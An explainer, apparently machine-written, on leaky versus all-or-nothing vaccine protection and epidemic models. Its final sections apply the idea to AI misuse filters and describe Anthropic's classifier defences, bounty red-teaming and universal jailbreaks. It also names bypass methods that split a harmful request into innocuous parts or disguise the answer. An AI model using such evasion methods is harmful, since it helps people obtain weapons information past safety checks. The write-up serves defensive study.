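# Leaky and all-or-nothing protection: what vaccine models say about imperfect AI misuse filters

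## What do leaky and all-or-nothing protection mean?

Leaky and all-or-nothing protection are two ways to model a vaccine that works only in part. A vaccine's efficacy is usually given as the percentage by which it cuts the risk of infection. Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, interpret an efficacy of 80% both ways. If protection is leaky, every vaccinated person has 80% less risk each time they are exposed to the infection. If it is all-or-nothing, 80% of vaccinated people are immune and the other 20% are unprotected. Researchers can't tell from the percentage alone which model is right, and they can seldom find out directly because they would have to follow people for a long time and count their repeated exposures.

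### One exposure and many

An exposure is one occasion on which infection could happen, such as a car journey with a contagious person or a bite from an infectious mosquito. Let p be the probability that one exposure infects an unvaccinated person, and let e be the vaccine's efficacy per exposure. With leaky protection, one exposure infects a vaccinated person with probability (1 − e)p. With all-or-nothing protection, a vaccinated person has a 1 − e chance of being unprotected, and one exposure infects an unprotected person with probability p, so the overall probability of infection is again (1 − e)p. If everyone in a study were exposed exactly once, the expected number of cases would therefore be the same for either vaccine.

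Further exposures separate the two. Leaky protection amounts to a fresh draw each time, at the same reduced odds. With all-or-nothing protection the only draw that matters for the vaccine took place at vaccination: the immune escape every exposure, and everyone else runs the ordinary risk. The probability of having caught the infection after n independent exposures is then:

- without a vaccine, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
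- with leaky protection, 1 − (1 − (1 − e)p)ⁿ
- with all-or-nothing protection, (1 − e)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

As an illustration, take p = 50% and e = 80%.

| Exposures | No vaccine | Leaky | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 20% |

The leaky column approaches 100%, while the all-or-nothing column cannot exceed 20%. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* (White, Griffin and colleagues, 2010) explains this difference for malaria. Every recipient of a leaky vaccine will eventually be infected if they keep getting infectious bites, whereas an all-or-nothing vaccine fully protects some recipients no matter how often they are bitten. A leaky vaccine therefore protects people with few exposures more effectively than people with many, as *Leaky Vaccines Protect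 Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) points out. Someone who visits a malarial region for a week is better protected than a resident, even though the vaccine acts on each bite in the same way.

For this reason, an efficacy figure needs a unit, such as per exposure or per period. The leaky vaccine in the table has an efficacy of 80% per exposure in every row. Over a period of ten exposures, its efficacy is only 35%, because 65% of vaccinated people catch the infection, compared with 99.9% of unvaccinated people. The all-or-nothing vaccine has an efficacy of 80% over a period of any length.

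### The vocabulary of epidemics

Outside a laboratory, exposures arrive over time rather than in fixed numbers, so epidemiologists describe the risk with a hazard, which is the risk of infection per unit of time among people who have not yet caught the disease. Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, multiply three factors to get the hazard: the number of contacts a person makes per unit of time, the share of those contacts who are infectious, and the probability that a contact with an infectious person passes the infection on. Leaky protection reduces the hazard by the same fraction for everyone who has it, which is how Pillai, Park and colleagues (2026) model it in *Heterogeneity in pre-vaccination population immunity can contribute to variability in vaccine effectiveness*. If the hazard stays constant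 at λ for a time T, the risk formulas above become 1 − exp(−(1 − e)λT) for leaky protection and (1 − e)(1 − exp(−λT)) for all-or-nothing protection.

Efficacy measured over a whole trial depends on how many contacts people have as well as on the vaccine, and extra contacts can cancel out the vaccine's effect. Halloran and her co-authors imagine a one-year trial with 5,000 people in each arm and a vaccine that halves the risk per exposure. The vaccinated people know they have had the vaccine, feel safe and double their contacts. Each arm ends the year with 100 infections, so efficacy over the year is zero even though efficacy per exposure is still 50%.

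Modellers track an epidemic by sorting the population into compartments. The simplest scheme has three: susceptible people, who can catch the infection; infectious people, who have it and can pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune. Many models add a fourth for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet transmit it. This compartment is usually called "exposed", which can be confusing because in other contexts an exposed person may not have been infected.

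In such a model, each new case raises the hazard for everyone still susceptible. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. In the model in *Epidemic modelling* (Britton and Lindenstrand, 2018), R0 is the rate at which an infectious person makes infectious contacts multiplied by the average length of the infectious period. If infectious people make an average of one infectious contact every two days and stay infectious for an average of four days, R0 is 2. A large outbreak is possible only if R0 is above 1.

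Coverage, c, is the share of people who have been vaccinated. An all-or-nothing vaccine makes a fraction e of them fully immune. A leaky vaccine lowers the hazard of infection for all of them but makes none fully immune. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2020) proved in *An infinite-dimensional SIS model* that the two have the same effect on R0 at equal average efficacy, so any difference between them must come from what happens after an epidemic has begun to spread.

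### Where the two models came from

A vaccine may protect some people better than others. Rahman (2013), in *Estimating Vaccine Efficacy Under the Heterogeneity of Vaccine Action*, traces this problem to Greenwood and Yule in 1915 and the two models to a 1984 paper by Smith, Rodrigues and Fine. That paper used the names model 1, in which the vaccine lowers everyone's probability of infection equally, and model 2, in which it protects a fraction of people completely and the rest not at all. Rahman credits the names "leaky" for model 1 and "all-or-nothing" for model 2 to Halloran, Haber and Longini (1992), in *Interpretation and estimation of vaccine efficacy under heterogeneity*, while White and colleagues divide the credit between Smith's group and Halloran's.

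The 1992 paper also gave the models a new use as bounds on a vaccine's efficacy. In the paper, a vaccinated population consists of layers, each with its own efficacy, and the summary efficacy is the average over the layers, weighted by their size. Often nobody can tell who belongs to which layer, and data from a single outbreak then give only an upper and a lower bound on the summary efficacy. The upper bound comes from the leaky model, where everyone is equally protected, and the lower from the all-or-nothing model, where some people are completely protected and the rest not at all.

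Research on HIV vaccines supplied a second set of terms. Several candidate vaccines had passed their first safety trials by 1993. McLean and Blower expected them to be imperfect, and in *Imperfect vaccines and herd-immunity to HIV* (1993) they looked for a way to compare different kinds of imperfection on one scale. Their chapter *Imperfect HIV vaccines, the consequences for epidemic control and clinical trials* (1996) names three kinds. A vaccine can fall short in take, the fraction of vaccinated people in whom it works at all; in degree, how much it lowers those people's probability of infection at each exposure; or in duration, how long the protection lasts.

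All-or-nothing protection fails only in take, meaning that the vaccine protects some people completely and the rest not at all. Leaky protection fails only in degree, so everyone gets the same partial protection. Protection can also fail in duration, either all at once in each person or gradually in everyone. White and colleagues describe a model of each kind of waning, both from Kanaan and Farrington. In the first, each person keeps the vaccine's full initial effect until some moment and then loses all of it, so a recipient has an even chance of still having it after one half-life. In the second, everyone's efficacy declines together, so a vaccine that began at 45% efficacy has 22.5% efficacy for everyone after one half-life.

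### Between the two ends

Few real vaccines are likely to be purely leaky or purely all-or-nothing. The strength of a person's response can depend on genes, nutrition, age and past infections, so vaccinated people are unlikely to all get the same protection or to split cleanly into protected and unprotected groups. Lee and colleagues describe the range between these extremes with two parameters: the share of vaccinated people who gain any protection, and the strength of that protection. These are take and degree under other names, and overall efficacy is their product. An efficacy of 80% can mean that everyone vaccinated gains 80% protection (leaky), that 80% gain full protection (all-or-nothing), or, for example, that 90% gain about 89% protection.

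Not every paper uses this convention. In the model by Ragonnet and colleagues, which Lee's group compares with its own, some people have full protection and everyone else has leaky protection. With both parameters at 50%, Lee's formula gives an overall efficacy of 25% and Ragonnet's gives 75%, so parameter values from one paper can't safely be reused in another.

A beta distribution lets every person have their own efficacy. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β, with a mean of α/(α + β). When both parameters are large, almost everyone lies close to the mean, so protection is nearly leaky. When both are close to zero, almost everyone lies near 0 or near 1, so protection is nearly all-or-nothing. *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* compares two beta distributions that both have a mean of 50%. Beta(2, 2) has a hump in the middle, while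 Beta(0.5, 0.5) is U-shaped, with most people towards the edges.

Even with the same average efficacy, the failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the efficacy distribution. In the earlier illustration, with an average efficacy of 80% and a 50% risk per exposure, the leaky vaccine has failed in 65% of people after ten exposures and the all-or-nothing vaccine in 20%. The figure is 59% if efficacy follows Beta(8, 2), which is hump-shaped, and 38% if it follows Beta(0.8, 0.2), which is a lopsided U.

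White and colleagues proved that this ordering holds however protection is distributed. A vaccine with a given average efficacy per exposure protects at least as many people as the leaky vaccine with that average, and at most as many as the all-or-nothing one. This is because the probability of escaping several exposures rises more and more steeply with efficacy, so when efficacy varies around the average, people above it gain more escapes than people below it lose. More intuitively, a person can have only one first infection, and when protection is uneven, many of the exposures that could have got through fall on people who have already been infected.

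An experiment on fish found that one vaccine's protection was well towards the all-or-nothing end of the range. Langwig, Wargo and colleagues (2017), in *Vaccine Effects on Heterogeneity in Susceptibility and Implications for Population Health Management*, exposed vaccinated rainbow trout to two strains of a virus at the same time. They used simultaneous rather than successive exposures because a first exposure temporarily makes a fish harder to infect. At the dose they chose, each strain alone would infect about half of the vaccinated fish. If the vaccine were purely leaky, 25% of the fish should then catch neither strain, 50% one and 25% both, while if it were purely all-or-nothing, 50% should catch neither and 50% both.

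Of the 75 vaccinated fish, 48% had neither strain, 25% had one and 27% had both. The best-fitting beta distribution for the susceptibility that remained after vaccination had a pronounced U shape, with α = 0.27 and β = 0.49. The prediction that an all-or-nothing vaccine produces no single infections assumes that unprotected fish always catch both strains, so the vaccine may have been even closer to all-or-nothing than the 25% suggests.

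### Infection, transmission and illness

So far, efficacy has meant protection against infection. A vaccine can also make people who do get infected less likely to pass the infection on or to fall seriously ill. Elbasha and Gumel (2006) list reduced infectiousness as a fourth mode of action in McLean and Blower's work, alongside take, degree and duration.

Halloran and colleagues (1997) use invented figures for whooping cough in households to separate a vaccine's effect on catching the disease from its effect on passing it on. An unvaccinated child exposed to an unvaccinated sick child falls ill 11% of the time. If only the exposed child is vaccinated, the figure drops to 5.5%, a 50% cut in susceptibility. If only the sick child is vaccinated, it drops to 6%, a cut of about 45% in infectiousness. If both are vaccinated, it drops to 3%, a combined cut of 73%.

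Ball and Sirl (2016), in *Evaluation of vaccination strategies for SIR epidemics on random networks*, give each vaccinated person two numbers, susceptibility and infectivity, both relative to an unvaccinated person. All-or-nothing protection sets both to 0 in the people for whom it works and leaves both at 1 in the rest. Leaky protection lowers susceptibility for everyone vaccinated but leaves infectivity at 1, so a vaccinated person who gets infected is as contagious as an unvaccinated one.

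Protection against illness can differ from protection against infection. In one trial of the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which White and colleagues cite, efficacy was 45% against first infection, 30% against clinical malaria and 58% against severe malaria. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the trial does not firmly rank the three, but calling the vaccine "45% effective" would not specify which outcome was measured.

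### The same question for AI filters

An AI misuse filter checks the requests people send to an AI model, or the answers the model drafts, and blocks those it classes as harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. Like vaccines, filters are imperfect, and an attempt to get a harmful answer corresponds to an exposure. Suppose testers send a filter a large set of harmful requests, once each, and it blocks 80% of them. The filter might miss any harmful request 20% of the time, at random. A user who sends the same request ten times then has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. Or the filter might always block 80% of the requests and never block the other 20%, in which case sending a request ten times works no better than sending it once. The testers would have to send the same requests again to find out which kind of filter they had.

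## How does the difference change an epidemic?

In the first days of an epidemic, hardly anyone has been exposed twice, so a leaky vaccine and an all-or-nothing vaccine with the same efficacy slow its spread equally. Their effects differ later, once vaccinated people have each been exposed several times.

### The compartment equations

Let S, I and R be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infectious and recovered. With no vaccine, the standard model is:

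- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

β is the rate at which one infectious person makes contacts close enough to pass the infection on. A share S of those contacts are with susceptible people, so infectious people cause new infections at the total rate βSI. The first equation subtracts this term and the second adds it. Infectious people recover and move from I to R at the rate γ, so the average infectious period is 1/γ. R0 is therefore β/γ, and the hazard for each susceptible person is βI.

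Now suppose that a share c of the population gets a vaccine before the epidemic begins. Let U be the share who are unvaccinated and susceptible, and V the share who are vaccinated but can still catch the infection. For a leaky vaccine with efficacy e per exposure, the equations become:

- dU/dt = −βUI
- dV/dt = −(1 − e)βVI
- dI/dt = βUI + (1 − e)βVI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

At the start U is 1 − c and V is c, because every vaccinated person remains partly susceptible. For an all-or-nothing vaccine they are:

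- dU/dt = −βUI
- dV/dt = −βVI
- dI/dt = βUI + βVI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

In the all-or-nothing model, V starts at (1 − e)c, and the other ec of the population are immune. Efficacy therefore lowers the infection rate of V in the leaky model and the starting size of V in the all-or-nothing model.

Lee and colleagues' model also has a compartment for infected people who are not yet contagious, which delays the epidemic without changing how many people it eventually infects. All these equations assume that people mix at random, that recovery brings lifelong immunity, that vaccinated cases are as contagious as unvaccinated ones, and that an exposure blocked by the vaccine does not change the person's immunity.

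### The same threshold for both vaccines

In both models, dI/dt = γI(R0s − 1), where s is the effective susceptible share, which counts each person in proportion to their remaining susceptibility. This share is U + (1 − e)V for the leaky vaccine and U + V for the all-or-nothing one. Infections grow while R0s is above 1 and decline once it is below 1.

Before the first case, s is (1 − c) + (1 − e)c for both vaccines, or 1 − ce. The first case therefore infects R0(1 − ce) people on average. Setting this to 1 and solving for c gives the herd immunity threshold:

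c* = (1 − 1/R0)/e

If the efficacy e is less than 1 − 1/R0, the formula gives a coverage above 100%, which means the vaccine cannot prevent an epidemic by itself. In *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models*, Middleton, Eales and colleagues (2026) use plausible values for three diseases as illustrations rather than targets. For an early COVID-19 variant, an R0 of 5 and an efficacy of 85% give a coverage threshold of 94%. For pandemic influenza, an R0 of 2 and an efficacy of 50% give 100%. For whooping cough, an R0 of 14 and an efficacy of 75% give 124%.

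### Why the epidemics still differ

Below the threshold, both epidemics start to grow at the same speed and peak when s has fallen to 1/R0, but the epidemic under leaky protection has to infect more people to reach that point. Under all-or-nothing protection, everyone who catches the infection was fully susceptible, so each infection lowers s by one person's full share. Under leaky protection, a vaccinated person who catches it was only partly susceptible, so their infection lowers s by only 1 − e of that share.

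Lee and colleagues simulated an infection with an R0 of 2.5 in a population where half the people had received a vaccine with 60% efficacy. The first case infects 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 people on average, whichever way the vaccine fails, and the turning point comes when s has dropped from 0.70 to 0.40. With the all-or-nothing vaccine, 30% of the population has been infected by then. Solving the leaky equations gives 37%.

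The final size, Z, is the share of the population infected by the end. Each infected person is infectious for 1/γ on average, so the hazard βI, added up over the whole epidemic, comes to βZ/γ, or R0Z. An unvaccinated person escapes infection with probability exp(−R0Z). With a leaky vaccine the total hazard shrinks to (1 − e)R0Z, while an all-or-nothing vaccine removes a share ec of the population from danger altogether. Lin, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*, give the resulting equations:

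- all-or-nothing: Z = (1 − ce)(1 − exp(−R0Z))
- leaky: Z = (1 − c)(1 − exp(−R0Z)) + c(1 − exp(−(1 − e)R0Z))

Z stands on both sides, so the solution has to come from a computer or from trial and error. For the case that Lee and colleagues simulated, the equations give the same totals as the simulation, and they also show who catches the infection:

| Share infected by the end | No vaccine | All-or-nothing | Leaky |
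|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 89% | 50% | 63% |
| Unvaccinated people | 89% | 71% | 79% |
| Vaccinated people | – | 29% | 47% |

About 9 of the 13 percentage points between the two vaccines come from extra infections in vaccinated people. The other 4 come from infections in unvaccinated people who would have escaped if the vaccinated people around them had caught and passed on fewer infections. Without transmission, those 4 points would disappear, but repeated exposure would still make the two vaccines perform differently.

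Indirect protection is the protection that unvaccinated people get from other people's vaccination. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a virus with an R0 of 1.2 enters a population of 500,000 in which 50,000 people have received a perfect vaccine. It infects 65,000 people, compared with 157,000 if no one were vaccinated. Of the 92,000 infections averted, 76,300 would have been in unvaccinated people and 15,700 in vaccinated people, a ratio of nearly five to one. The ratio of indirect to direct effects is roughly 1/(R0 − 1), so indirect protection exceeds direct protection when R0 is below 2 and matters little when R0 is above 4.

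The total is large partly because so many people are unvaccinated. Vaccination averts 0.31 infections per vaccinated person and 0.17 per unvaccinated person. Lin and colleagues found that, for imperfect vaccines with the same efficacy and coverage, the benefit to unvaccinated people is closer to the benefit to vaccinated people when protection is all-or-nothing than when it is leaky.

### Where the gap is largest

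Lee and colleagues compared the two vaccines for R0 from 1 to 3 and for efficacy and coverage each from 50% to 100%. Vaccination took place either before the epidemic or after 10% or 25% of the population had become immune through infection. They defined a vaccine's impact as the percentage by which it reduces the epidemic's final size. In the case above, the impact is 44% for the all-or-nothing vaccine and 29% for the leaky one.

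The all-or-nothing vaccine did at least as well as the leaky one in every combination. It did better by 5 points or more in about 35% of them, and by about 30 points at most. The gap was largest when R0 was high, efficacy was around 50%, and many people got the vaccine early. It is small when efficacy is very high or very low, because under both models few vaccinated people catch the infection in the first case and many do in the second. There is also no gap above the herd immunity threshold, where neither vaccine allows an epidemic.

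The final-size equations show how the gap can get so large. Suppose R0 is 3 and everyone gets a vaccine with 50% efficacy. If the vaccine is leaky, everyone is half as susceptible, so the infection spreads as if R0 were 1.5 and infects 58% of the population. If the vaccine is all-or-nothing, the infection spreads only among the unprotected half and infects 58% of them, or 29% of the population. Without a vaccine, 94% would be infected, so the leaky vaccine prevents 38% of infections and the all-or-nothing vaccine prevents 69%.

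Vaccination campaigns often run during an epidemic. Lee and colleagues also simulated a campaign that vaccinated 5% of susceptible people a day until it had covered half the population, again with an R0 of 2.5 and 60% efficacy. The epidemic infected 60% of the population when the vaccine was leaky and 49% when it was all-or-nothing. Across many simulated campaigns, the daily pace affected this gap more than the final coverage did.

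They then chose conditions that roughly resembled three waves of COVID-19, without trying to recreate the waves themselves:

| Wave that inspired the scenario | Coverage | Efficacy | Infected, leaky | Infected, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, winter 2020–21 | rising to 60% | 90% | 37% | 37% |
| United States, Delta, summer 2021 | 50% | 80% | 54% | 49% |
| Portugal, Omicron, winter 2021–22 | 90% | 50% | 41% | 27% |

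Assuming the wrong kind of protection would not have affected the forecast in the first scenario, but would have made it wrong by 14 percentage points in the third, where almost everyone had a mediocre vaccine.

### Who should be vaccinated first

Lee and colleagues found that the choice between leaky and all-or-nothing protection can change how a model ranks vaccination strategies, as well as how many infections it predicts. Modellers often trust the ranking more than the exact number of infections. The study divided a population into two equal groups and allowed only one to be vaccinated. People in one group were more susceptible, while people in the other were more infectious once they caught the disease.

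If protection is all-or-nothing, it is best to vaccinate the group that contributes more to R0, because vaccination permanently removes some of its members from the epidemic. With a leaky vaccine, the other group can be the better choice. Highly susceptible people may still be susceptible enough after vaccination to catch the infection over repeated exposures, so their doses are largely wasted. The same doses might nearly eliminate infection in the less susceptible group. In some of the cases where the two models disagreed, the choice of group changed the vaccine's impact by about 20%.

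The two models also disagreed when the less susceptible group responded better to the vaccine or was more likely to fall severely ill. In some of these cases, especially at high R0, the leaky model favoured the more susceptible group and the all-or-nothing model favoured the less susceptible group. So leaky vaccines should not, as a general rule, go to less susceptible people. The models rarely disagreed when the groups were equally susceptible but differed in other ways.

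Differences in exposure raise the same problem, because a leaky vaccine does least for people with the most contacts. *Leaky protection reveals three patterns in the relative advantages of vaccination strategies* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a household survey to model the contacts of 2,279 residents of one community. In the model, residents can also catch the infection outside the community, and they can catch it again after recovering. The paper compares giving a leaky vaccine to the most exposed half of residents with giving it to the oldest half, many of whom had few contacts.

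The better strategy depended on how easily the infection spread. These are the results for an initial efficacy of 80%:

| R0 | Lower peak | Fewer people ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | most exposed first | most exposed first |
| 3.0 | most exposed first | oldest first |
| 18.6 | oldest first | oldest first |

At an R0 of 3, vaccinating the most exposed people first reduced the number of people infectious at the peak by about 71, but an extra 3.6% of the population eventually caught the infection. Vaccination delayed infection in highly exposed people, which spread cases out over time, but many of them still caught it. Vaccination made people with few contacts more likely to avoid infection altogether. At an R0 of 18.6, it hardly mattered who was vaccinated first, since over 99% of residents caught the infection under either strategy.

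Gavish and Katriel, whose earlier model Xing and colleagues cite, also found that giving a leaky vaccine to less exposed groups can come close to minimising the total number infected when transmission is high. Xing's group found that with all-or-nothing protection, shifting doses towards the most exposed still lowered the peak in a high-transmission case, but the total number infected showed no clear trend. The R0 values at which the ranking changes come from a single community and may differ elsewhere. Vaccinating the oldest people first reduced expected deaths more than random vaccination in every setting Xing's group tried, because older people are more likely to die if they catch the disease.

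### Vaccines that make cases less contagious

A vaccine can reduce both susceptibility per exposure, by eS, and the infectiousness of people who still get infected, by eI. *The Impact of Model Building on the Transmission Dynamics under Vaccination* tracks infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people a case in each group infects. When people mix at random, the table reduces to a short formula.

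An unvaccinated case infects R0(1 − c) unvaccinated people and R0c(1 − eS) vaccinated people on average. Each vaccinated case goes on to infect only 1 − eI times as many people as an unvaccinated one would, so it counts as that fraction of a full case. Adding the two groups gives a reproduction number of R0[(1 − c) + c(1 − eS)(1 − eI)], which can also be written as:

R0[1 − c(1 − (1 − eS)(1 − eI))]

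Suppose R0 is 2.5, coverage is 80% and both effects are 50%. A vaccinated person then contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% as much to transmission as an unvaccinated one, and the reproduction number is 2.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 1. With only one of the two effects, it would be 1.5 and the epidemic would grow.

*The use of vaccines to control pathogen spread in pig populations* gives the threshold in another form, (R0 − 1)/(R0 − Rv), where Rv is the reproduction number when the whole population is vaccinated. In the example, Rv is 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the threshold is again 80%. If Rv is above 1, no level of coverage can stop the infection.

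Whether protection is leaky or all-or-nothing makes no difference if a vaccine reduces only infectiousness. Lee and colleagues found the same final size for a vaccine that makes every vaccinated case 50% less contagious and one that makes half of them completely non-contagious. Such a vaccine doesn't affect who catches the infection, so the mix of more and less contagious cases stays the same throughout the epidemic. When protection against infection is uneven, the most susceptible people tend to catch it first, which changes the mix of people still at risk.

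Protection against symptoms may have no effect on transmission. *Optimizing vaccine allocation for COVID-19 vaccines* models protection against infection separately from protection against symptoms after infection. A vaccine with 50% protection of each kind would prevent 75% of symptomatic disease. One that prevents 75% of infections would prevent as much symptomatic disease but do more to slow an epidemic.

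### Infections that never go away

An epidemic in a closed population runs out of people to infect. When births keep supplying new susceptible people, an infection can become endemic, which means that it persists indefinitely. Magpantay, Riolo and colleagues modelled vaccination against such an infection, and *When vaccines are imperfect* (2014) presents their work as a possible explanation for childhood diseases that are hard to control despite high coverage. Akhavan Kharazian and Magpantay (2020), in *The honeymoon period after mass vaccination*, restate the model. If people are born and die at the rate μ, and a share c of newborns get a leaky vaccine, the equations for susceptible people are:

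- dU/dt = (1 − c)μ − βUI − μU
- dV/dt = cμ − (1 − e)βVI − μV

Births add to both groups, infection removes people at the same rates as before, and deaths remove the rest. The full model also includes vaccine failures in take and duration. The share of protection that remains after all three kinds of failure replaces e in the threshold formula. If each kind of failure is 20%, that share is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

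When an infection has settled at its endemic level, each case causes one more on average, so the effective susceptible share is 1/R0, whatever the vaccine. The level of infection still depends on the kind of protection. For a given reproduction number under vaccination, it is highest when protection is purely leaky, because people with a leaky vaccine remain at risk from exposures for the rest of their lives, and many eventually catch the infection. For example, with an R0 of 7.5, close to the value that Akhavan Kharazian and Magpantay use, vaccinating 90% of newborns with a vaccine of 80% efficacy reduces long-run infection in the model by 83% if the vaccine is all-or-nothing and by 51% if it is leaky.

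In the first decades of a vaccination programme, cases can fall well below their eventual level. Most adults are already immune when the programme begins because they had the disease as children, and vaccination sharply reduces infection among the young. As older people with natural immunity die, people who have had only an imperfect vaccine gradually take their place, and the disease returns even though neither the vaccine nor the coverage has changed. Epidemiologists call the early low a honeymoon period.

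In simulations with 90% of newborns vaccinated, infection under the leaky vaccine dropped at first, rebounded, and slowly settled at a higher level than under the all-or-nothing vaccine or one that gave everyone full protection for a limited time. The time-limited vaccine had the longest honeymoon, with infection staying below its new long-run level for about 50 years before returning in large waves. The all-or-nothing vaccine produced only smaller swings around the same long-run level.

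Real case counts can show a similar pattern, although other causes are hard to rule out. Akhavan Kharazian and Magpantay point to a possible ten-year honeymoon in whooping cough reports from Massachusetts. *Quantifying the impact of vaccination on pertussis dynamics in Sweden* fits a leaky-vaccine model to Swedish whooping cough cases and suggests that a resurgence after about 2005 may mark the end of a honeymoon that began when Sweden resumed vaccinating infants.

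*Vaccination Programs for Endemic Infections* (Ragonnet, Trauer and colleagues, 2015) compares long-run levels of disease before and after vaccination, and calls the percentage reduction across the whole population "overall effectiveness". With a vaccine efficacy of 70%, overall effectiveness was 70% for an all-or-nothing vaccine and 63% for a leaky one. Raising R0 to 5 cut these figures to 44% and 23%, while at an R0 of 1.75 the two vaccines did about equally well. The leaky vaccine also did relatively worse when efficacy was low. At 20% efficacy, overall effectiveness was 20% for the all-or-nothing vaccine and 12% for the leaky one, but at 90% efficacy there was no difference.

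### When people can catch the infection again

Those comparisons assumed that a past infection gave no protection against the next one, but Ragonnet and colleagues also varied this assumption. When a past infection cut the hazard of later infection by 40%, both vaccines reached an overall effectiveness of 98%, because disease was still fairly common without vaccination but very rare with it. When a past infection doubled the hazard instead, overall effectiveness was 47% for the all-or-nothing vaccine and 29% for the leaky one.

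Immunity from infection can also be leaky or all-or-nothing. *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination* (Gutierrez and Gog, 2026) covers the consequences for a single epidemic without births or deaths. Let φ be a recovered person's susceptibility relative to someone who has never been infected or vaccinated. If immunity is all-or-nothing, a fraction φ of those who recover are as susceptible as before and the rest are immune for life. If it is leaky, everyone who recovers has φ times their original hazard of infection, however many times they have had the disease. In each version, the vaccine gives the same kind of protection as infection does.

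With all-or-nothing immunity, the share of people infected at least once is (1 − ce)f. Here f is the final size of an ordinary epidemic without vaccination whose reproduction number is (Re − φ)/(1 − φ), and Re stands for R0(1 − ce). For every first infection there are (1 − 1/Re)φ/(1 − φ) reinfections. With leaky immunity, let x be the share of unvaccinated people who never catch the infection. It satisfies:

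1 − (1 − c)x − cx^(1 − e) = (1 − x^φ)/(φR0)

Each side is the share of the population infected at least once, and the total number of infections per person is ln(1/x)/R0.

Reinfection widens the gap between leaky and all-or-nothing protection. In the earlier case, with an R0 of 2.5, 50% coverage and 60% efficacy, the equations gave 50 infections per 100 people with all-or-nothing protection and 63 with leaky protection. If infection gives 80% protection rather than complete immunity, so that φ is 0.2, the figures rise to about 60 and 96.

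The leaky equation holds only while R0 is below 1/φ, which Gutierrez and Gog call the reinfection threshold. Above it, one case causes more than one new case even when everyone has already had the disease, so the infection becomes endemic even without births. If φ is 0.4, this happens once R0 exceeds 2.5. The kind of vaccine protection does not change this threshold in their model, because recovered people are all equally susceptible whether or not they had the vaccine. With all-or-nothing immunity, the epidemic always ends, however high R0 is, because each round of infections leaves more people permanently immune.

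## What counts as coverage and efficacy for a misuse filter?

The epidemic formulas describe a vaccine by its coverage, the share of people who got it, and its efficacy, the fraction by which it cuts their risk. Misuse filters have counterparts to both, but many of the figures developers publish measure something else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its filters in enough detail to tell these figures apart.

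### One filter before the model and one after

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two filters around a Claude model. Each filter is a classifier, here a language model trained to score text for harmfulness. The training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules on what the guarded model may and may not help with. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Another language model writes harmful and harmless examples to fit the rules, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them so the classifiers learn from more varied text.

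Once the classifiers are in place, a request goes through these steps:

1. The input classifier scores the request and blocks it if the score is too high.
2. If the request passes, the model starts to write an answer.
3. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

Either classifier alone can block an exchange. The guarded model is also trained to refuse many harmful requests, so the filters only have to catch any it doesn't refuse.

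The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need a detailed, correct answer at each one and couldn't easily spot a wrong answer. A jailbreak that works only now and then would therefore be much less useful to them.

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

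None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. However, a later summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers.

The prototype was too strict for everyday use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma's group then trained classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and needed less compute, and ran automated tests on them. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without these classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The 0.38-point increase therefore doesn't describe the prototype that people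 spent thousands of hours testing.

### A cheap filter in front of a stronger one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two kinds of attack got past the 2025 design. One splits up a harmful request so that no part of it looks suspicious. The other disguises the answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request. Both work because neither classifier reads the request and the answer together.

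The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. It was harder to get past, but it cost 50% more to run. To bring the cost down they turned to a cascade, in which a cheap first filter checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final version it works like this:

1. While the model writes, a probe scores every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes for each token. The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.
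2. If the score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

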